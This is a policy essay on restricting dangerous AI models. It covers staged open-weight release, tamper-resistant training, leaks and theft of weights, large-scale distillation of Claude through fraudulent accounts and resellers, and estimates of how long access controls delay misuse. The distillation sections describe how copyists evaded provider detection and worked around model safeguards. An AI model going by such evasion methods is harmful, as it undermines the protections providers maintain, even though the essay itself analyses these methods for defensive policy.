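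Such a delay lets defenders use the new model to look for flaws before attackers have it, but it can't help with flaws that programmers have yet to create or discover. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A two-week wait in August made little difference to such attacks, and 60 days would not have made much more. Browser developers have to shorten the time between writing a fix and delivering it.

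Offering the model as a hosted service first also lets the developer watch how people misuse it and cancel publication of the weights if the results are bad. Moonshot AI had 11 days to do this between the launch of Kimi K3 and the date it had set for releasing the weights, which is a short time in which to notice a patient attacker.

### Protection inside the weights

A developer who wants to publish safely has two main technical options, and neither is yet good enough for a treaty to rely on.

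The first is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. This is the better supported of the two, but the evidence that it holds up well against hostile fine-tuning comes from models of about seven billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 400 times as many. A filtered model could also still use dangerous text that a user supplied. Filtering might therefore do little to hinder a group that had the right scientific papers and a model able to interpret them.

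Filtering is also much more promising for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general model. Hacking ability depends on a detailed understanding of ordinary software, and nobody would want to use a model without that for programming. GLM-5.3's hacking skills grew as Z.ai scaled up its later training, which surprised the company, and filtering out hacking manuals might not have prevented this.

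The other option is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer simulates attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail or ruin the model's general abilities. Early versions looked strong in their inventors' tests, but other researchers broke some of them with modest changes to the attack. The developer has to choose a defense before releasing the weights, and attackers can then work indefinitely on a copy that the developer can no longer change. These weaknesses are consistent with AISI's finding that current techniques are insufficient.

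A treaty could still require both measures as precautions. They make misuse harder for people with little skill, and filtering may do more than that in biology. But an institute should decide whether to permit publication by having its own team try to make the model dangerous. If the team fails, that is much stronger evidence of safety than the developer's use of an approved technique.

### Duties on hosting sites

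Most people get published weights from a few large sites, which a government can regulate. The law could require these sites to ask for the testing institute's certificate before listing a covered model, and to remove covered models that lack one. This would help most in the first hours after an unlawful upload, before many people have copied the file.

A duty on hosting sites to block banned model files could be evaded. A site can automatically recognise an exact copy of a banned file, but changing a few weights defeats a simple comparison. Uploaders can also use a site in another country or share the file directly between users' computers. The duty would still deter casual users and make it harder for legitimate companies to build services on an unlawful release.

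A treaty may do better to regulate companies that run published models for customers. These companies have customers' account and payment details and can see their requests, so a treaty could apply the same customer checks to a dangerous open model as to a closed one. Someone running the model on their own hardware would avoid these checks, which matters more as dangerous models get smaller.

### How to verify a release rule

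The best argument for regulating publication is that other governments can check compliance without entering a laboratory, because anyone can download a published model and test it. CAISI did not need an inspection agreement or China's permission to test GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service.

A duty of result, which would work badly for custody, is therefore reasonable here, at least for releases by known developers. A state can promise that companies under its authority will not openly publish a covered model, since it can see them do so and punish them. (An anonymous leak is a separate problem.)

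Inspectors can't tell from the weights what data the developer used, or whether the national institute really carried out its tests before approving the release. Two institutes may disagree about whether a model gives "substantial" help, and a dangerous ability may appear only after fine-tuning that neither of them tried. Above all, inspection comes too late to prevent harm from that release. It works by making violations embarrassing and damaging, which influences companies that plan to release more models.

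### The July 2026 letter and its critics

Kimi K3 set off a public dispute about whether governments should restrict open weights at all. The Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open models, and on 24 July technology companies responded with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Xinhua counted 32 signatories that day, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI (*Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). PPC Land reported 77 by the time Anthropic replied three days later, and Microsoft puts the final number at more than 270.

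Much of the letter, whose text appears in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026), concerns economics. It says open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for every task, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. The letter admits that the risks are "real and distinct", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But it opposes prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

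The suspension of Fable 5 in June supports that last point. Anthropic's customers lost the model in an evening, and no government could have done the same to a hospital that ran an open model on its own servers. The claim about defence also has some support, because Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that this is overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware crew can.

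Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He mainly objected to the assumption that openness favours defence. He fears that a capable model might quickly help somebody turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. In its post, Anthropic calls for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, controls on chips, and action against large-scale distillation.

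The two sides are closer than the headlines suggested, but they disagree about whether a developer may still publish a model that fails the test. The test is only advice unless failing it blocks publication, and blocking publication would be a prohibition for that model, which the letter seems to oppose. Amodei has the better argument about biology, because the human body can't be patched like software, and the letter's examples come almost entirely from software. It is less clear who has the better argument about hacking. A treaty could therefore set a strict rule for biological capabilities and require a longer staged release, without a ban, for most hacking capabilities.

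Both sides have money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most signatories have business interests in open models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI face price pressure from Chinese ones. It also cites a New York Times report that both companies were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter.

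Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a different case for openness, based on unequal access to computing. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the chips AI needs. For most of the others, a downloaded model is the main way to have advanced AI without sending data abroad. Gomes argues that if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, users will turn to informal channels and to providers outside Western rules, where nobody can supervise them. He would instead put controls into chips, under an institution somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The chips could attest to what they are running and limit unapproved work.

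His point about fairness is strong, and a release rule should come with affordable hosted access for countries that lose a free model. The evidence for displacement is weaker, because it comes largely from chip smuggling and from employees who use forbidden chatbots at work. Neither shows what would happen if governments blocked the release of a few dangerous models while thousands of harmless ones remained available. Controls built into chips would miss the hardware that people already own. They might eventually constrain a group that needs a rack of new machines to run a model the size of Kimi K3, but they would do little about a small model on an old computer.

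China's position matters most, because its companies publish the strongest open models. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models but, as Özcan and colleagues note, deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. China's July 2025 plan for global AI governance encourages open-source cooperation and wider access for developing countries. This policy wins Chinese companies users abroad and gives poorer countries their own copies of models, where American companies would only sell them access. A limit on publication would therefore hurt China more than the United States, whose leading developers mostly keep their best models closed, and China would presumably want something in return. Z.ai's delay suggests that Chinese companies might at least accept tests and a waiting period.

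According to The Decoder, the White House was considering bans in July and preferred banning specific Chinese models to a general ban. Banning a model would keep law-abiding American companies from using it, but a terrorist could still download it.

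## Leaks, theft and copying a model through its answers

A terrorist may also be able to get a model that its developer never meant to publish. Someone with permission to hold the weights can leak them, an outsider can steal them, or a customer can use the model's answers to copy much of its ability, which is called distillation. News reports often call all of this theft. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes foreign groups breaking into American networks, but the White House memorandum behind the story concerns distillation, which requires only an account.

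A treaty has to keep these losses apart because they involve breaches of different duties.

| | Leak by an authorised holder | Theft by an outsider | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who breaks a duty | The holder, who could keep the copy but not pass it on | The intruder, and the custodian if its security was below standard | The customer who breaks the terms of use, and the provider if it neglected checks that the law required |
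| Can anyone reverse it? | Only before the copy spreads | Only if police find every copy | No, though the provider can cut off further answers |
| What might have prevented it | Fewer holders, marked copies, approval by two people | Secure storage, limits on outgoing data | Identity checks, monitoring, less revealing answers |

A technician at a cloud company who is allowed to repair the servers but not read the weights is harder to classify. If he copies the file, I would call it theft, because his permission covered the machines and not the model. Whether it counts as a leak or a theft, the custodian's best precaution is to give fewer people a way to reach the file.

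### The known cases

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked hosting sites to remove copies, but people kept sharing the files directly between their computers. Within days, a programmer was running the smallest version on a laptop.

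The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of a customer with early access put a compressed copy of an older model online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its model. He did not demand that the copy be taken down, and jokingly suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

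NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images, reported in October 2022 that an intruder had broken into its code repositories. Files that users identified as its image-generation models soon appeared online.

The *International AI Safety Report* identifies no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are consistent with this, since both apparently came from people who had received the weights legitimately. NovelAI may be an exception. The company confirmed the break-in and the loss of software and source code, but its public statement did not clearly say that the intruder had taken weights. If the leaked files were genuine, as users who ran them believed, then an outsider has stolen model weights at least once, though the model was a modified version of a freely available image generator rather than a frontier model.

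No developer appears to have confirmed such a theft in 2026 either. The Russian-speaking extortionist never reached the unreleased model he wanted. The large losses that American companies reported that year came from distillation.

### Ten custodians

LLaMA and the Mistral model got out after their developers had given copies to other people. Each new holder is another chance of a loss. Suppose that ten custodians hold the same dangerous model and each has a 5 per cent chance of losing a copy in any year. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one loss in a year is

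1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

Better security that cut each custodian's risk to 2 per cent would reduce the total to

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

Over five years, the same calculation gives a 92 per cent chance of at least one loss if each of the ten custodians has a yearly risk of 5 per cent, and 64 per cent if each has a yearly risk of 2 per cent. To keep the total yearly risk to 5 per cent, each custodian would have to reduce its own to about 0.5 per cent. Having fewer custodians may be easier. Five custodians at 5 per cent each have a 23 per cent chance of at least one loss in a year, not much worse than the 18 per cent for ten at 2 per cent.

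Independence means that a loss by one custodian doesn't change the chance of a loss by another. That is doubtful for companies that use the same software and cloud hosts. The chance of at least one loss would be 5 per cent if their losses always happened together and 50 per cent if they never did, so 40 per cent is towards the top of the possible range. But a flaw that they all share could also raise each custodian's risk above 5 per cent, and a gang that fails to steal from one custodian can try another.

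The custodians are also unlikely to be equally careful. If nine each carry a 1 per cent risk and one carries a 10 per cent risk, the combined risk is again about 18 per cent. Without the careless one, it would be less than 9 per cent. A treaty body with a small budget should therefore spend most of it on the weakest custodians.

A single theft can defeat the purpose of the agreement for every party, because the thief can copy the weights without limit and use them anywhere. A country whose laboratories have never lost a model is as exposed to the stolen one as the country that lost it. The theft does less harm if the thief doesn't share the weights, or if people can already download an equally capable model.

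If a developer released a model as LLaMA was released, to 1,000 approved researchers who each had a one in 200 chance of passing on the weights, a leak would be more than 99 per cent likely. A developer that sends a model to that many people should assume that the weights will become public.

### How distillation gets past a locked file

Someone who distils a model collects pairs of a question *x* and the teacher's answer *y*, and adjusts the student's weights θ to make the sum of

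−log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*)

over all the pairs as small as possible. Here *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student would give the teacher's answer to that question. The sum gets smaller as the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did. A laboratory that distils its own model can also use the probabilities that the teacher gave to words it did not choose, so it learns more from each example. An outsider usually sees only the finished text.

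Copyists can use a teacher for more than its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of asking Claude to write out its reasoning step by step and to grade answers against a list of criteria. The written reasoning shows a student how to reach an answer. A developer can use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the successful ones. Copyists may also have the teacher write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

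The measures that protect the weights file don't stop this kind of copying, because the provider sends out the answers on purpose. Even a strict limit on outgoing data would not help. The largest campaign that Anthropic had reported by June involved 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, at about four bytes per token, the answers totaled about 115 gigabytes, or 30 kilobytes a second. That would fit within a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, which is strict enough that stealing a one-terabyte weights file would take 116 days.

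### The fraudulent accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, shared payment methods and technical data that in some cases matched the public profiles of company staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

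On 10 June Anthropic wrote to the senior members of the Senate Banking Committee about a larger campaign. The company accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* adds that the operators were after Claude's ability to do software engineering and carry out long tasks independently.

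Anthropic's September report on misuse covers seven Chinese laboratories. Infobae's Spanish-language article *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the figures for each company. All the numbers below are Anthropic's own.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
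| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Z.ai | June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them together would double-count some of the activity. The September report gives over 3,500 accounts, far fewer than in June, and a peak of nearly three million exchanges a day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). At that peak, an account averaged up to about 860 exchanges a day, which should look suspicious. The accounts in the June letter averaged only about 26 a day, which is normal for a busy programmer, so a provider that checked them one by one would probably have found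 nothing wrong.

Moonshot AI and DeepSeek alledgedly forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude in secret and kept the answers for training. Infobae reports that Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 questions in ten days, through 5,380 accounts mostly in Singapore and Japan, and showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. This kind of distillation is harder to detect because repetitive prompts are among the main signs of distillation, and real customers' questions vary.

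Developers can copy a model even without false accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that they can buy chat logs from services whose customers used an American model legitimately. Identity checks can't prevent this, because every customer was genuine. A provider could forbid such sales in its contracts, but it would have to discover them to enforce the ban.

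### The American advisory and the replies

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. According to the agencies, their software switched routes whenever a provider blocked one, and checked the answers for signs of tampering by the provider.

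The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share information and subtly alter their answers to suspected copyists. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists alterations such as shallower reasoning, inconsistent style and a silent switch to a weaker model. These could make the copied data less useful, but they could also harm innocent customers. A hospital wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it, so it could not appeal. An open refusal is safer for customers in medicine or security.

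China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral, common technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if the US government used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also accused the US government of overreach on behalf of private commercial interests.

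The companies have said little in their defence. Alibaba had no comment on the June letter, according to Eastland. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the advisory (*China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

The ministry is right that distillation is common. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. But Moonshot had published that model's weights, so Thinking Machines needed no false accounts. Elon Musk's xAI is a better example for China's argument. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports OpenAI's claim that Musk admitted under cross-examination to using its models' output to train xAI's. The ministry's statement,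 as Xinhua reports it, defends distillation in general but does not mention fraudulent accounts, which are the stronger part of the American complaint.

Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* objects that the agencies provided no evidence. The agencies do name companies, models and methods, but outsiders mostly have to trust their attribution, and some details are odd. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 had been public since January 2025. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also list one of OpenAI's open-weight models among those that Moonshot distilled, though anyone may download it.

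I don't think these errors discredit the main accusation, because several companies have reported the same behaviour. Just Security mentions that Google observed attempts against Gemini, and that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. But these companies all compete with the accused, so a treaty body would need to see the records before ruling on a complaint.

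### How much ability a copy gains

The US government has not been fully consistent about how much of a model's ability distillation transfers. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in April that the copies do not reproduce the full abilities of the American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he described them as models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost.

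Experiments suggest that how well distillation works depends on the skill being copied. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style well enough to impress human judges, but improved little on tasks that those answers did not cover. Two years later, DeepSeek had much more success with its own R1 model. It trained one version of an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning and another on examples generated with R1. On a hard mathematics competition, the first version solved 47 per cent of the problems and the second about 73 per cent. R1 itself, with some twenty times as many weights, solved about 80 per cent. Distillation therefore seems to work well for skills that show in the written answer, such as mathematics and programming, as long as the model being trained is already decent.

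The amounts of data are consistent with this. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to about 150 billion tokens. Moonshot used more than 15 trillion tokens, about a hundred times as many, in the first stage of training Kimi K2. The copied answers can't have replaced that stage, but they may have mattered a great deal in the later stage, which teaches a model to reason and use tools.

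The dates for Kimi K3 also suggest the later stage of training. The agencies say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Because of the American suspension in June, the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which is too short for Fable 5 to have contributed much except near the end of training.

A treaty aimed at terrorists and criminals is mainly concerned with whether copying a model also transfers its dangerous abilities. If a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, someone copying it through its answers gets only refusals on that subject. Infobae reported that Z.ai tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, found its defences too hard to get past and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Safeguards on the strongest model thus seem to have protected its most dangerous skills to some extent. They cannot stop a copy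 from gaining general improvements in reasoning or programming, which it may then apply to hacking.

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. Developers can train the new model to refuse harmful requests, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 does refuse some, but these refusals offer little protection once the weights are published.

A gang could also distil a model itself. At $25 per million tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.8 in June, 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $5,000. But the gang would have little reason to do this when a company has already done it on a much larger scale and published the result. Distillation is therefore most likely to help a terrorist when a legitimate company copies a closed model and releases an open one.

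This suggests that a treaty should not try to ban distillation, because China would refuse and researchers everywhere use the technique. Each government could instead forbid companies in its territory from using false identities or unauthorised resellers to access another country's models. This rule would also protect Chinese providers. A safety test before publication would apply to the student model however it gained its abilities.

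### What a treaty can require after a loss

Prompt notice to the other parties is the most valuable duty after a theft, because it may reach them while there is still only one unlawful copy. The sample custody article allows 72 hours for a report to the government, which is too long for a first warning. In that time, a one-gigabit line can send out about thirty copies of a one-terabyte file, and every recipient can send more. A custodian should report a suspected theft within hours and supply the details later. The notice should include what the model can do, digital fingerprints of the files and the method of entry, so that other custodians can close the same gap.

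Reporting a theft cannot recover model weights that are already on public download sites, but it can still prevent the next theft. A government may prefer to hide an embarrassing loss, however. A treaty could encourage honesty by treating a prompt report as evidence of good conduct and concealment as a separate, more serious breach. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September would be an obvious route for such reports.

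Hosting sites should remove stolen weights as they would an unlawful release, but removal achieves little once many people have the file, as Meta found with LLaMA. A treaty should also ban companies from using weights they know to be stolen. Otherwise, businesses would build services on the stolen model and have an interest in keeping it available. A distilled model has its own weights, so a host cannot recognise it by comparing files with the original.

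Computing providers can compare customers' stored files with the fingerprints in the notice, and can look more closely at new customers who rent enough machines to run the stolen model. Encrypting the file or changing it slightly defeats the comparison. Checking new customers is more useful for a model as large as Kimi K3, which few criminals could run on their own equipment. It would not have helped against the version of LLaMA that ran on a laptop.

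Warning defenders is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on how many copies exist. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can give software companies and hospitals access to the same model so they can look for those flaws themselves. If it is good at biology, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests more strictly, and health agencies can watch for particular diseases. A warning should therefore describe the danger precisely enough for defenders to act on it, so parts of the warning have to stay confidential.

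## How much time access controls buy

Defenders can act on a warning only if they have time before the attack. Controls on weights and on customers buy some of that time by delaying the spread of a dangerous ability, such as writing working attacks on common software. The delay ends when the earliest of these events happens:

- a developer publishes the weights of a model with the same ability;
- somebody leaks or steals a closed model that has it, and the copy spreads;
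- the group that wants the ability can afford to train a model of its own.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why no such delay is permanent. The best model costs more to train each year, so a policy aimed at the frontier can concentrate on a few huge projects. But a terrorist who wants help with smallpox needs only a model with a fixed level of capability, and once somebody has reached that level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

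### When a group could train its own model

Suppose that a model with the dangerous ability costs *C* dollars to train today, that a group has *B* dollars, and that the cost of the same ability falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years the cost is *C* ÷ *r*<sup>*t*</sup>. The group can afford the model once that cost has fallen to *B*, which takes

*t* = ln(*C* ÷ *B*) ÷ ln *r* years.

For a training run on the scale of Grok 4, *C* is about $700 million. If the group has $1 million and *r* is 3, it has to wait ln 700 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 6 years.

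The value of *r* is very uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, found that the computing needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. Their later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives about sixfold by its main method. Ho reviews these and other figures in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets sixteenfold or sixtyfold from the same data, depending on the averaging method.

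| Yearly fall in cost (*r*) | Wait with $1 million | Wait with $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0 years | 3.9 years |
| 6 | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 2.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 16 | 2.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 60 | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |

The choice of *C* also matters a good deal. Half a year after Grok 4, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored about the same with roughly a ninetieth of the computing. At $2 per chip-hour, the Kimi run would have cost about $8 million. Starting from that cost, a group with $1 million would have to wait 1.9 years if *r* is 3, but only nine months if *r* is 16.

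But Moonshot AI had skilled researchers and, if Anthropic's accusations are right, millions of Claude's answers to train on. A criminal gang with the same money would probably take longer. The formula gives the date when money stops being an obstacle, but a lack of expertise may still be one.

### Why the estimates of *r* differ

Ho and colleagues started in 2024 from an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

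*L* = *E* + *a* ÷ *N*<sup>α</sup> + *b* ÷ *D*<sup>β</sup>.

Here *L* is the error in predicting text, *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants. The estimate represents progress by making each weight and each piece of data count for more each year, at the rate that best fits models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only the first stage of training, which uses the most computing power. Much recent progress has come from later stages, so threefold is probably too low now.

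MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 and included the later stages. For each level on an index of capability, it found the models that had reached that level with less computing than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The slope of the line is the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach that level. MIRI calls this catch-up. It is usually faster than progress at the frontier because a latecomer can distil the leader's model and already knows that the goal is reachable. Catch-up is the relevant rate for misuse, since a group seeking to misuse a model only wants to repeat what somebody else has done.

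MIRI's method is more direct but uses very few models, only two for some capability levels. Its estimates of how much the computing needed for a given level falls each year run from twofold to about 30,000-fold. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a critic objected that the results depended on models such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods. MIRI left out Grok 3 and another suspect model and still got a median of sixteenfold. The critic withdrew that objection but maintained that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and that models which reason at length move some of the computing from training to use. Even so, the critic expected the computing needed for one level to fall about thirteenfold in the year to September 2026.

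These estimates all concern computing, but the formula is in dollars. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year. Combined with a threefold annual fall in the computing required, this makes *r* about 3.9 and shortens the six-year wait to 4.8 years. However, the rent for H100 chips rose in 2026, so people renting them got less computing per dollar.

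Defenders also gain time because some improvements in method help mainly in large training runs. Ho describes an experiment in which the advantage of modern language models over an older design grew from about 6-fold to 26-fold as the computing increased thirtyfold. A group with $1 million would miss much of such a gain. Extrapolated to runs of 10²³ operations, the experiment implies that the computing needed falls only 2.23-fold a year, and that the group would wait about eight years. This estimate rests on one study, whose largest runs were 100,000 times smaller than the ones it extrapolates to.

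### How open releases limit the other controls

Most of these waits are much longer than the gap between closed and open-weight models, which Epoch AI estimated at about four months in general and six to seven months in hacking. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as long as public tests suggest. Doubling the general estimate gives eight months, which is still short compared with a wait of several years.

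A group without large machines has to wait somewhat longer for an open model it can run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. Renting is also an option, and it is getting cheaper. Gomes cites an analysis in which the price of using a model of fixed quality fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

The value of weight security therefore depends on what developers publish. Take again the ten custodians of one dangerous model, and suppose that a loss by any of them puts it within the group's reach. If losses occur at an average rate of λ a year, and the ability spreads anyway after *T* years, the average delay is

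(1 − *e*<sup>−λ*T*</sup>) ÷ λ.

When each custodian has a 5 per cent chance of losing the model in a year, λ is about 0.51. If better security reduces that chance to 2 per cent, λ falls to about 0.20.

| Yearly risk for each custodian | Average delay if an open model arrives after 4 months | Average delay if none does and the group trains its own after 3.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 3.7 months | 20 months |
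| 2 per cent | 3.9 months | 31 months |

The same improvement in security gains about six days in one case and eleven months in the other. Customer checks have the same limit, since a provider can turn away a sect's front company in January, but the sect may be able to download an equally good model in May.

But the gap is an average, and a closed model can be much further ahead in a particular skill, which makes strict custody of that model more valuable. AISI cautions that its figures for hacking do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps two closed models made in April 2026.

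A rule on publication could also lengthen the gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing more capable models, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. If the two countries instead restricted only publication, their companies would keep advancing, but a developer in a third country might still need a similar time to produce and publish a model at today's level.

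### Non-proliferation or resilience

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that governments should keep dangerous AI from malicious actors. Toner describes their strategy as tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that people could misuse, and building safeguards into the models. She reads them as wanting to prevent access indefinitely.

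Toner accepts the premises of the usual argument for strict non-proliferation: advanced models could make terrible attacks much easier, some people would attempt them, present defences would not reliably stop them, and one success might kill thousands or millions. She rejects the conclusion that only strict non-proliferation can help. Governments would have to watch ever more people and machines to hold back a fixed capability as it gets cheaper, and they would still fail.

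Toner proposes instead to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears in frontier models and when it becomes available to almost anyone. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She supports modest measures to lengthen the buffer, such as keeping new frontier models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. She also wants better forecasts, so that defenders can start preparing before a capability appears.

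*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already described this approach in general terms. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion, and argues that controlling diffusion becomes less feasible as more companies develop advanced models. The measures it describes avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. For a biological attack, these might be screening DNA orders, protective masks and a vaccine, respectively.

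Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on resilience and less on delay. They developed this view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* and defend it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think non-proliferation can provide a few months' delay at most. They also consider it brittle because it relies on a single barrier, which could be broken by one discovery that made training much cheaper. The damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences in the meantime.

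The disagreement is partly about how long a delay is possible. The evidence on falling costs supports Toner's view that a capability can't be kept from spreading forever. Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a "few months" is less certain, because it depends on companies continuing to publish models close to the frontier. A handful of companies decide whether to publish such models, and governments could stop them. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise this but reply that a government would then need the power to license models and restrict open weights, and that its demands would keep growing.

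The two sides also disagree about the drawbacks of control. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harms, burdens people who are not responsible for them, and bypasses the normal process of government. The American suspension of Fable 5 did all three. A narrow test before publication, approved by a legislature, would not bypass that process, though it would still burden developers for what others might do. Kapoor and Narayanan point to the American government's attempts to keep encryption from criminals by restricting it, when encryption later became the basis of online banking. That example is a fair warning about vague powers, but it is a weaker argument against a rule for a few models that an institute has tested and found able to help cause mass deaths.

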